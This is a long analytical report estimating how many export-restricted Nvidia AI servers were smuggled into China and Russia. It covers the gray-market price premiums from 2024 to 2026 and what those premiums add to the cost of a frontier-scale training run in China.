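In 2024, Bloomberg used customs records from two trade-tracking firms to identify 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 AI servers that an Indian company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported to Russia between April and August. The shipments were worth $300 million and went to two Russian trading companies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co exports Dell Technologies servers to Russia despite intl restrictions*. The 998 servers with available specifications all had Nvidia H100s. The other 113 may have held AMD chips.

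Shreya is a pharmaceutical company founded in Moscow in 1995. According to *NVIDIA AI Chips Are Ending Up in Russia via India*, it sold Russia about $22 million of medicines between January 2022 and August 2024, so its five months of server exports were worth almost 14 times as much as its drug sales in that period. The exports were legal in India, which has not joined the sanctions on Russia, but CNAS counts them as smuggling because US sanctions prohibit supplying Russia with such chips.

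At eight chips per server, the shipments contained 8,888 chips, about 5 percent of what the reference run needs. The price works out as follows:

$300 million ÷ 1,111 ≈ $270,000 per server

$270,000 ÷ 8 ≈ $33,800 per chip, including its share of the server

The Russian price was ordinary. It was 4 to 10 percent below the official price of an H100 server in early 2024, which was $280,000 to $300,000. It was 10 percent above the roughly $245,000 per server that Megaspeed's subsidiary paid on a bulk order. It was also 4 percent above the $260,000 average that TechSpot gives for the model, though that figure may be another estimate from the same shipments rather than a market price. At about the same time, Chinese buyers paid $383,000 to $412,000 per H100 server on large orders.

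The Indian records are strong evidence of how many servers went to Russia, but they don't reliably show what a Russian AI developer paid for them. They therefore don't establish that Russia got its servers more cheaply than China. The $300 million is the value recorded when the servers left India, before the two Russian importers added their markup, whereas a Chinese broker's price is what the final buyer paid. The importers may also have paid Shreya amounts that never appeared on a customs form.

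### What carries over to AI chips

In Risinger and Hilgenstock's data, integrated circuits carried some of the smallest premiums that Russia paid China, while the premium on computer-controlled machine tools rose from a modest level before the war to about 300 percent in 2025. The leading makers of those tools are in the countries that imposed sanctions, so Russia has little alternative to the Chinese versions, and it buys too few to negotiate lower prices.

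The market for AI accelerators is more like the market for machine tools than the one for ordinary chips. Many companies make ordinary processors and controllers, distributors everywhere stock them, and a designer can often substitute one for another. Top accelerators come almost entirely from Nvidia, which can inspect its customers and cut them off. The replacements are also poor, and CNAS counts only two models trained on Chinese chips among the 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025.

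The number of competing sellers seems to matter in both trades. In 2024, when dozens of Chinese dealers were offering H100s, the premium on large orders was 28 to 47 percent, similar to the premium Russia pays across all countries combined. By late 2026, dealers were running out of B300 servers and the premium was 300 to 450 percent, at or above the premium Russia pays for machine tools. The similarity may be partly coincidental, since the goods and methods are so different.

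The Russian premium has a partly different cause from the premium on smuggled AI chips. A Chinese manufacturer selling bearings to Russia breaks no Chinese law and can charge more because its rivals have left the market. Someone who diverts a B300 server also has to charge enough to cover seizures and the risk of prison. The Russian figures mostly measure market power, so they can't be used to estimate how much a smuggler would add for risk.

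Arms factories and AI developers also respond differently to high prices. A $5 controller is a tiny part of a missile's cost, so a rise to $20 will have little effect on how many an arms factory buys. Servers are one of the largest costs of training an AI model, so a developer facing the same percentage increase may order fewer, use older chips or rent computing capacity abroad. Sellers of ordinary electronics could therefore charge a 300 percent premium for years without losing many customers, while sellers of accelerators might not be able to.

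The method used in these studies does not transfer directly to servers smuggled into China, because it depends on exporters declaring what they sell. Most of the chip sellers interviewed in the reports CNAS collected said they used simple tactics such as false labels to avoid detection.

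## How the premium changes with order size, total supply and speed

A large order of smuggled servers might cost more per chip than a small one, the price might rise for everyone when Chinese buyers as a group want more, and a buyer in a hurry might pay extra. A developer that wanted the 165,000 H100e of the reference run within a few months would face all three effects at once. There are no honest customs records for smuggled servers, so the evidence on these effects comes from a few reported orders and from estimates of how many chips reached China.

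### Larger orders

Among the three large H100 orders of 2024, the premium over an ordinary server price of $300,000 was 28 percent on the largest and 37 percent on the smallest. There was no visible surcharge for size, but three orders are too few to establish a bulk discount.

The markup in a more recent case also seems close to the going rate. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a group sent 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers and made a profit of about $21 million, according to World Journal. That is about $284,000 a server, or a markup of 52 to 57 percent if the group paid the US price of $500,000 to $550,000. The premium on a B300 was 14 percent in late 2025 and 82 percent in April 2026, so the markup would fit sales made between those dates. World Journal doesn't date the sales, and other middlemen may have raised the price afterward.

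There are no resale prices for orders above 4,800 chips. Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips includes about 10,000 H100s under the name Aperia and 5,600 under the name Li Ming, with original values of $250 million and $140 million. Both work out to exactly $25,000 a chip, so the values are probably estimates. CNAS cites a Singapore case involving $390 million of servers, in which the authorities arrested three people. The two values add up to the same amount, so both entries probably come from that case.

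The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on the list. Megaspeed paid ordinary prices, and the pass-through company in the Supermicro case presumably did too. No source reports what buyers in China paid for chips in either case, so there is no evidence about the premium in the channels that may have moved the most chips.

A larger order could raise or lower the price per server. It spreads the payment that middlemen want for the risk of prison over more servers, but it also attracts attention, such as an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Most dealers' customers bought far fewer chips than a training cluster needs. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the reference run would take at least 550 orders of that size.

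### How many chips reached China

The effect of total demand depends on how big the market is. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of the market's size in April 2026. It covers chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 and excludes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Each smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI modeled these two steps separately, as diversion and resale, to see whether the totals agreed. Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for every uncertain input and record the range of results.

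The diversion model starts from the list of cases, which adds up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of both ranges cuts the list to about 190,000. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 80 percent of what the reports allege is accurate, which leaves about 150,000. It also assumes that 25 percent of diversion has been reported, and dividing by that share gives about 600,000. The model's median is 530,000 instead because the model draws from the full range of each input.

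Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI varies this share from 10 to 80 percent, which in this simplified calculation gives totals of 1.5 million and 190,000 H100e respectively. The model's 90 percent interval is almost the same, at 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based its 25 percent figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), so the figure is an analogy rather than a measurement of smuggling.

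The resale model instead multiplies the number of dealers by the sales of each. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints, 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each, give about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks dealers and brokers handle about 82 percent of the trade and users import the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000. For 2025 it assumes a wider range of 20 to 200 dealers, because fewer reporters counted them that year. It also allows for much larger sales per dealer while the H20 restriction was in force. The model's median for the two years combined is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

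Combining the two models gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gave the diversion model more weight, but the result is closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them pulls the median up.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | uses CNAS | 169,000 |
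| 2025, chips | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000, from CNAS | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100e | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| 90% interval for 2025, H100e | none | 176,000 to 565,000 | 189,000 to 1.29 million |

The 136,000 is Epoch AI's version of the CNAS estimate, which CNAS rounds to 140,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds a simulated figure for 2025 to CNAS's figure for 2024, for a total of 452,000 H100e. It counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100, although about a third were weaker A100s in CNAS's model. Correcting for that would lower the total by nearly 40,000.

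For 2025, Epoch AI's chip count is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its H100e figure is 54 percent higher because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips were Blackwells. The B200 was the most popular model in the Financial Times investigation, which supports that assumption.

The estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk builds on CNAS, Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, and all three rely on the same newspaper investigations. News of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Another indictment of that size could move any of the three estimates by a similar amount.

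### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs data cited in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought around 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. If the Chinese import values included a markup of 30 to 50 percent, the figure would fall to 120,000 to 140,000 H100e. Either way, this route alone would account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's total.

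False export declarations would produce this mismatch. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipper had declared them as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If they had left the country, Malaysia's records would not have shown them as servers. An importer in China has less reason to lie, since resale is generally legal there.

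Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Many servers also contain no AI chips.

Seizures have been much smaller than the gap. Malaysian customs links the airport shipment to a network behind at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Those cases are worth a little over $25 million, less than 1 percent of the gap, although the largest seizures came in 2026 and the gap covers 2024 and 2025.

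Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, traced the serial numbers of the 72-chip Blackwell rack found in Shanghai to a sample unit it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte says it had the necessary export permits and a signed promise that the buyer would not resell to restricted destinations. The rack is equivalent to only about 180 H100s, but its path shows that hardware sold lawfully with the right paperwork can still end up in China.

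### Volume and premium from 2024 to 2026

The table sets Epoch AI's volumes beside the premiums on complete servers.

| Year | Volume, median | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 159,000 H100e | 28 to 37% on large H100 orders |
| 2025 | 480,000 H100e | about 50% on the B200 in mid-year, 14% on the B300 at the end |
| 2026 | no estimate, probably lower | 82% on the B300 in April, 300 to 450% in December |

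Volume tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the premium rose slightly by the summer and then fell for the newest chip. In 2026 the premium rose sharply while smugglers were losing suppliers.

These figures are a poor basis for estimating how much more smugglers supply when the price rises. Economists call this the supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity sellers deliver divided by the percentage change in price that caused it. Between the CNAS median premium of 30 percent for 2024 and the 50 percent reported for mid-2025, the price rose from 1.3 to 1.5 times the ordinary price, an increase of about 15 percent. The volume rose 200 percent, so the elasticity would be about 13, which would make supply extremely responsive to price. The same calculation for 2025 to 2026 gives a negative number, because the price rose while the volume probably fell.

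Neither number measures how smugglers respond to price, because supply and demand were both changing. In 2025, buyers wanted more banned chips after the H20 restriction, and smugglers found new ways to deliver them, allegedly including the pass-through company in the Supermicro case. When supply and demand both grow, volume rises but the price can move in either direction. In 2026, supply shrank while Chinese AI companies needed more computing power, and both changes push the price up. Measuring the supply response would require a change that affected only demand.

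The H20 restriction of April 2025 comes closest to a test of how supply affects the premium, since it removed a legal substitute without directly affecting the smugglers. But the price of a B200 server fell between May and July, as more of these servers arrived. The US then lifted the restriction in July, and gray-market demand seemed to weaken, according to Epoch AI. China later restricted H20 imports, and nobody knows whether the gray market recovered.

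Demand also changed in 2026 in ways the price doesn't reflect. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that many Chinese technology companies kept Nvidia hardware off their own books for fear of US sanctions. Some that could no longer afford a server looked for one to rent. Renting a smuggled server still adds to demand, but through a lessor.

### What one extra buyer could do to the price

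Nobody appears to have measured the supply elasticity for smuggled chips, so the effect of a very large buyer can only be illustrated with assumed values. Suppose every other buyer keeps buying the same amount whatever the price. The market then has to supply the extra chips, and for small changes:

price rise ≈ extra demand as a share of the flow ÷ supply elasticity

Epoch AI's median flow for 2025 is 480,000 chips. The reference run's 165,000 chips would add about 34 percent to that flow if the developer bought them over a year. If the developer bought them in three months, they would add 138 percent to an average quarter's flow of 120,000.

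| Supply elasticity | Price rise, bought over a year | Price rise, bought in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 275% |
| 1 | 34% | 138% |
| 2 | 17% | 69% |

The three-month figures are rough because the formula is unreliable for large changes. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5 at every price, the rise would be 81 percent over a year and 464 percent over three months. Sellers also need time to find more servers, so the elasticity is probably lower over three months than over a year.

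These percentages are increases in the price, not in the premium. Starting from the 14 percent premium of late 2025, a 69 percent price rise produces a 92 percent premium, and a 17 percent rise produces a 34 percent premium.

The price rise depends as much on the size of the market as on the elasticity. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval for 2025, the reference run would equal 87 percent of the year's flow, and an elasticity of 0.5 would imply a price rise of about 175 percent. At the high end, 1.29 million H100e, the run would equal 13 percent of the flow, and an elasticity of 2 would imply a rise of about 6 percent.

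Assuming that other buyers keep purchasing the same amount makes the results too high. In practice, some would drop out as the price rose, leaving chips for the newcomer. If they cut their purchases by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in price, adding that response to the supply elasticity in the formula gives a price increase over a year of 23 percent at a supply elasticity of 0.5 and 11 percent at 2. How many would drop out depends on their alternatives, which are limited. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

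One buyer may have tried something close to this. In August 2026, Leiphone described a company in eastern China that was looking for B300 servers, possibly more than 10,000. That many would hold about 200,000 H100e, which is more than the reference run needs and about 42 percent of the 2025 flow. Quotes also rose about 42 percent from then to October 10, which would imply an elasticity of 1. But Nvidia was tightening its checks in the same weeks, and no source reports how many servers the company got.

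The November rule on rented capacity could add more demand for smuggled chips than any single developer. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100e abroad (interval 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice the amount smuggled in 2025. If companies that lost access tried to replace a tenth of that capacity with smuggled chips over a year, they would add 21 percent to the 2025 flow. The price would rise about 43 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 11 percent at 2.

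### Waiting times and empty shelves

Reports of delivery times are scarce, and the few that exist cover different goods.

| Date | Goods | Wait | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Larger H100 preorders from the Journal's sellers | one to two weeks | no surcharge reported |
| September 2026 | B300 servers under contract | four to eight weeks | 10.3M yuan |
| September 2026 | B300 servers that sellers said were in stock | none | over 15M yuan |
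| December 2026 | B300 servers from one Shenzhen reseller | out of stock | no offer |

The gray market was still a quick way to get chips in 2024. The two September 2026 prices are the only pair that measures the premium for faster delivery. A server available immediately cost at least 46 percent more than one delivered in a month or two.

Lost computing time can't explain the difference, because a wait of six weeks costs only around 3 percent of a server's value. Some of the remaining 43 points may be only the gap between what sellers ask and what buyers pay. Much of the rest probably reflects the chance that a seller would break the contract. Suppose a buyer whose seller defaults gets the money back without a penalty and then has to pay 18 million yuan, roughly the October price. Waiting is as expensive as paying 15 million yuan at once if the chance of default is 61 percent:

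10.3M + 0.61 × (18M − 10.3M) ≈ 15M

That default rate is very high but not absurd, since a broker in this market believed that most servers in stock came from broken contracts.

Deadlines also make buyers hurry. In March 2025, a Hong Kong importer called Profit New traded $8.7 million of Nvidia chips in a single day, probably to get ahead of the April restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is almost two-thirds of the value of all the gray-market shipments that C4ADS (2026) documented on routes through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The records don't show whether the importer paid extra. Some of the most valuable shipments had suspiciously round values and no weight, freight or insurance figures, so a price per chip calculated from them would be unreliable.

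By late 2026, buyers often struggled to find a server at all. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, wrote in early November that renting abroad and buying cards that comply with US rules were both becoming harder. Later that month, a trader told the New York Post that the only chips left were those Nvidia had already shipped or that were in transit, and that after those it would "probably be very hard to get any more into China," according to Hindustan Times.

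The price does not seem to settle neatly at the level where demand matches supply, as it should in principle, because some sellers favor one large customer or sell only to buyers who commit to further orders. A newcomer offering a high price could still lose to a customer with better connections, and small buyers might never be offered the servers.

Supply would limit a large buyer in a hurry before price did. The reference run needs more than the 120,000 H100e that reached China in an average quarter of 2025, so even a buyer who outbid everyone for three months would have come up short. The Financial Times reported $1 billion of sales over roughly three months of that year, which Epoch AI estimates at about 44,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of what the run needs. The fastest flow in the court papers is the $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors say reached China in about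 three weeks. At that pace, about 29,000 H100e every three weeks, the run's chips would have taken around four months to arrive, even if the pass-through company had sold to no one else.

Spreading purchases over a full year avoids much of the price pressure but leaves early deliveries idle. If chips arrive steadily for 12 months and the run starts at the end, the average chip waits six months, an eighth of a four-year life. With a three-month buying period, the average wait is six weeks, or about 3 percent. The difference, roughly 9 percent of the purchase price, is small compared with the price rises in the illustration, and a developer could reduce the loss by using the early chips for experiments. In 2026, though, a buyer who spread purchases over the year would have done badly, because the price of a B300 server roughly tripled between April and December.

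## What the premium adds to a frontier-scale run

A 400 percent premium on servers raises the cost of a training run by less than 400 percent, because the developer also pays for networking, buildings, electricity and staff. The increase depends mostly on what share of the servers' price the developer charges to the run. At late 2026 prices, the reference run's servers would cost almost $20 billion more in China than elsewhere, but a developer that used them for four years would charge only about $1.4 billion of that to the run.

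### Servers, buildings, power and staff

Epoch AI estimates that a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned and operated by a large American cloud company, costs $8.5 billion a year. To convert purchase prices to yearly costs, it multiplies them by a factor that covers depreciation and financing, which is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings.

Multiplying the capital costs in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by these factors gives a rough split:

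| Item | Purchase price per gigawatt | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $30B | $7.2B | 75% |
| Buildings, cooling, land and other | $14B | $1.8B | 19% |
| Electricity | none | $0.6B | 6% |

The electricity figure uses the newer model's assumptions: 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71 percent of capacity on average, and 14 percent more power for cooling and other overhead. The $9.6 billion total is higher than $8.5 billion because the newer model has different capital costs.

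Other estimates attribute a smaller share of the cost to computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein analysts allocate $3.4 million of the $5.9 million cost of a 72-chip Blackwell rack to computing hardware and the rest to physical infrastructure. That is 58 percent of the capital, compared with 68 percent in Epoch AI's figures. Estimates of the total cost per gigawatt also differ, at $35 billion for Bernstein, $44 billion for Epoch AI and $50 billion to $60 billion for Nvidia.

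Hardware includes the switches and cables that connect the servers. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this network makes up about 19 percent of a cluster's purchase price. On that basis, the servers alone account for around 60 percent of a data center's annual cost.

Staff are the other large expense. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.9 billion on staff. Staff made up 41 percent of those two combined. The share was 25 percent at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Some of these employees presumably work in sales or administration. Cottier and colleagues counted only research and engineering staff on four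 models released between 2020 and 2023, and put the share at 29 to 49 percent, counting pay in company stock.

### The reference run, line by line

The reference run needs 165,000 H100e, and a B300 counts as about 2.5:

165,000 ÷ 2.5 = 66,000 chips

66,000 ÷ 8 = 8,250 servers

A large buyer outside China would pay roughly $600,000 per server in late 2026. Resellers in China ask about $3 million, but the best-documented Chinese price is the 10.3 million yuan (about $1.54 million) in September's purchase contract. The full purchase price is:

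8,250 × $600,000 = $4.95 billion

8,250 × $1.54 million = $12.7 billion

8,250 × $3 million = $24.75 billion

At the $550,000 that several news reports use, the ordinary price would be about $4.5 billion.

The run occupies the servers for 100 of the 1,461 days in a four-year life, or 6.84 percent, which is close to the 6.6 percent that Epoch AI's factor gives for 100 days. The remaining costs need a few assumptions. Networking adds 23 percent to the ordinary price of the servers, following Cottier and colleagues. Each chip needs a little under two kilowatts, so the cluster draws about 125 megawatts. Building and electricity costs match Epoch AI's figures.

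| Charged to the run | Ordinary price | September contract | December quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $339M | $870M | $1,694M |
| Networking | $78M | $78M | $78M |
| Buildings, cooling, land and other | $62M | $62M | $62M |
| Electricity | $20M | $20M | $20M |
| Total | $499M | $1,030M | $1,854M |

The December price makes the computing 3.7 times as expensive. Servers make up 68 percent of the ordinary cost, a larger share than in the per-gigawatt split, because a B300 server at $600,000 costs more per unit of power than the hardware in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. The table leaves out maintenance and data center employees, and it uses American costs for everything except the Chinese servers. It also assumes a Chinese buyer pays the ordinary price for networking equipment. Nobody seems to have reported what that equipment costs on the gray market.

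Including staff costs reduces the premium's effect further. If staff take the same share of spending as at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, servers are about 40 to 50 percent of what a developer spends on building models. A 30 percent premium then raises the development budget by 12 to 15 percent, and a 400 percent premium makes it roughly 2.6 to 3 times as large. These shares are approximate because all three companies rent much of their computing power, and the rent includes the provider's other costs and profit.

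The ordinary total of $499 million is low compared with an older forecast. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million, and found that the cost of the largest runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The gap is consistent with the suspicion that 5e26 operations is somewhat small for a frontier run in late 2026.

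### Keeping, reselling or losing the servers

Charging the run for 100 days makes sense only if the developer has other work for the servers during the rest of their life, as most developers would. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. If the reference run took a share in this range, the developer's whole research program would keep the cluster busy for 440 to 1,040 days.

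The premium applies to the experiments as well. It adds $1.36 billion to the run, so it would add $6 billion to $14 billion to the whole program. A developer far behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because it can copy methods that already work. MiniMax's higher percentage is consistent with that, but Z.ai's isn't. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

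The share of the price charged to the run also depends on whether servers lose value evenly. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value in a year, as newer chips offer more computing for the money. At that rate, a new server would lose about 8.8 percent in its first 100 days, and the premium charged to the run would rise to $1.75 billion. Spreading the premium over the two and a half years before Blackwell sales to China might become legal would raise the charge to $2.2 billion.

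A developer that plans to sell the servers afterward should count only the difference between the purchase and resale prices as its hardware cost. If the Chinese price stayed at $3 million per server and used servers sold for 10 percent less, the run would cost $2.5 billion in hardware. A developer that bought the servers in April 2026 at $1 million each and sold them in October at $2.5 million would have made a profit of about $12 billion on paper. But selling all 8,250 servers at once would probably lower the price a lot, since they hold about a third as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China in 2025. If the price fell to the ordinary level, a developer that had paid $3 million per server would lose the entire $19.8 billion premium.

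A developer certain to lose the servers should count their full price. Most buyers face only a chance of loss. The servers are still worth about $23 billion after the run, so a 10 percent chance of losing them costs $2.3 billion on average, more than the $1.7 billion charged for using them. The two costs are equal when the chance of loss is about 7 percent, whatever the price per server.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amount charged to the run. A developer that can't borrow needs the full purchase price before training starts, even if it will use the servers for years. At Chinese prices in December, that would be nearly $25 billion for the servers alone.

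### Renting the same computing power

Denain and Wu convert training operations into rent by dividing by the work a chip does in an hour and multiplying by the hourly price. For B300s at 35 percent utilization and the late November index of B300 rents:

5e26 ÷ (2.5e15 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 159 million chip-hours

159 million × $7.19 ≈ $1.14 billion

This is 2.3 times the ordinary cost of owning the equipment for the same period. For earlier models, Cottier and colleagues' estimates from public rental prices were about twice as large on average as their estimates from purchase prices. Rent also covers the provider's staff, profit and idle time.

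Renting at the index price is therefore cheaper than owning smuggled servers only when the premium exceeds about 190 percent. The premium was below that level for most of the period since 2023, so a Chinese developer with several years of work may have had good reason to buy. By December 2026 renting had become cheaper. Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent one B300 server at the American rate for about six years of continuous use, probably longer than the chips' useful life. Under the November rule, however, a Chinese company can no longer easily rent at that rate. If rents in China rise to the $11 to $17 per chip-hour that a landlord would need to charge after paying $3 million for a server, the run would cost $1.7 billion to $2.7 billion.

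Splitting the rental among many providers adds several costs at once. The table applies the upper estimates one after another to the $1.14 billion.

| Rental | Total rent |
|---|---|
| One large rental at the index price | $1.14B |
| Small lots, 31% dearer | $1.49B |
| Chips idle while sites exchange data, 20% more | $1.79B |
| 20% more operations because sites share results less often | $2.15B |

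The last line is close to the $2.2 billion calculated from on-demand H100 prices for the same kind of run. If small lots cost no more than large ones and the chips were idle only 4 percent of the time, the surcharge would be about $50 million.

### Three premiums and a smaller run

The next table applies premiums from different years to the same servers at the same ordinary price of $600,000. The smaller run uses 5e25 operations and needs 825 servers for 100 days.

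| Scenario | Premium | Added to purchase, reference run | Added to the run's cost | Added to purchase, smaller run | Added to the smaller run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 2024 | 30% | $1.5B | $102M | $149M | $10M |
| Middle, mid-2025 | 50% | $2.5B | $169M | $248M | $17M |
| High, December 2026 | 400% | $19.8B | $1,355M | $1,980M | $136M |

At each year's actual prices, the premium would have cost a developer less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, a developer needed 20,625 H100 servers at about $300,000 each, and a 30 percent premium added $1.9 billion. A year later, the B200 did about 2.5 times as much work per chip, so 8,250 servers were enough. Press reports of a 50 percent premium imply an ordinary price of about $300,000 per B200 server, so the premium added $1.2 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* says that sellers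 could make more than $100,000 on each server, which implies at least $825 million for a cluster of this size.

Buyers of B300s paid an even smaller premium in late 2025, at 14 percent. At today's ordinary price, that premium would add $47 million to the cost charged to the reference run, which is less than the assumed cost of its buildings.

### What changes the answer most

The next table starts from the high scenario, in which the premium adds $1.36 billion to the run's cost, and changes one input at a time.

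| Input | Values tried | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 14%, 450% | $0.05B, $1.52B |
| Share of the premium charged | 100 days of four years, all of it | $1.36B, $19.8B |
| Utilization | 50%, 15% | $0.95B, $3.16B |
| Life of the servers | seven years, three years | $0.77B, $1.81B |
| Size of the run | 1e27 operations | $2.71B |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit throughout | $0.68B |
| Ordinary price, with the Chinese price fixed at $3M | $770,000, $550,000 | $1.26B, $1.38B |

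The premium has the widest range, a factor of about 32, but nearly all of that comes from differences in purchase date. A buyer in December 2026 faces a premium of 300 to 450 percent, which adds $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion to the cost. For that buyer, the accounting matters much more than the remaining range in the premium, because charging the entire premium to one run multiplies the added cost by almost 15.

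The 15 percent utilization comes from the low end of the range that Denain and Wu used for pre-training and related work on the H800, the slower chip that Nvidia made for China. They chose a lower range than usual because the H800 has less memory and network bandwidth than the H100. A cluster of smuggled B300s wouldn't have those limits, but an owner without Nvidia's support might struggle to reach 35 percent. Denain and Wu assume even lower utilization for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because the model spends much of that time generating text. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning would need more servers, and the buyer would pay the premium on each.

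The choice of American price caused much disagreement over the December premium, but it hardly affects the added cost in dollars. Using $550,000 instead of $770,000 raises the premium from 290 to 445 percent but the added cost by only about 10 percent, because the Chinese price is much higher than either figure.

The same errors can also compound. At 15 percent utilization the run would need 19,250 servers, and a buyer who had to abandon them would lose about $46 billion more than at ordinary prices. With 8-bit arithmetic and the 14 percent premium of 2025, the added cost would instead fall to about $24 million.

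### Budgets and the number of servers for sale

A leading developer could probably afford the premium charged to the run, even at December's prices. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. The added $1.36 billion would be about a third of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. Budgets have grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity worldwide grows 2.5-fold a year, and if Anthropic's research computing budget grew only that fast, the premium would be about 13 percent of it in 2026.

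Paying for the servers up front would be much harder. The $19.8 billion premium is twice Anthropic's total spending in 2025, when its revenue was $4.5 billion. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies. That amount would cover 85 percent of the servers at the ordinary price and 17 percent at the December price.

Smaller Chinese developers are limited by money even without a premium. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, less than half of the reference run's ordinary cost. MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months of 2025, and December's premium on the run of 5e25 operations would add almost exactly that much. Both companies rent their computing power, so they would pay the premium through higher rental prices.

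Richer companies in China would run out of servers before they ran out of money. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, 32 servers are 0.4 percent of the 8,250 that the reference run needs.

One trader said people in the business had earned around $15 million a month from B300s and other chips, according to Hindustan Times. As a very rough guide to scale, that would equal five B300 servers a month at $3 million each if it was one seller's revenue, or about six if it was profit. Supplying the reference run within a year would take all the sales of more than 100 such sellers. Two resellers told the South China Morning Post that deliveries were taking several weeks or longer, according to Freedom Bunker.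 Chinese companies also compete with foreign buyers for the available supply, since a seller in Shenzhen has Russian and Iranian customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

The $24.75 billion is therefore the price of an order that nobody seems to be offering to fill. It multiplies a $3 million quote for one server by 8,250, and an order that large would raise the price. If the price rose by 34 percent, the middle case for a purchase spread over a year at 2025 volumes, the servers would cost another $8.4 billion.

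Legal purchases don't easily solve the shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. It also estimates that Google has about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, which implies roughly a million for all Chinese companies combined. The reference run would occupy about a sixth of that. Epoch AI later estimated from customs and production records that 10 percent of computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. This would give Chinese developers more capacity, though the two estimates cover different periods and count different things.

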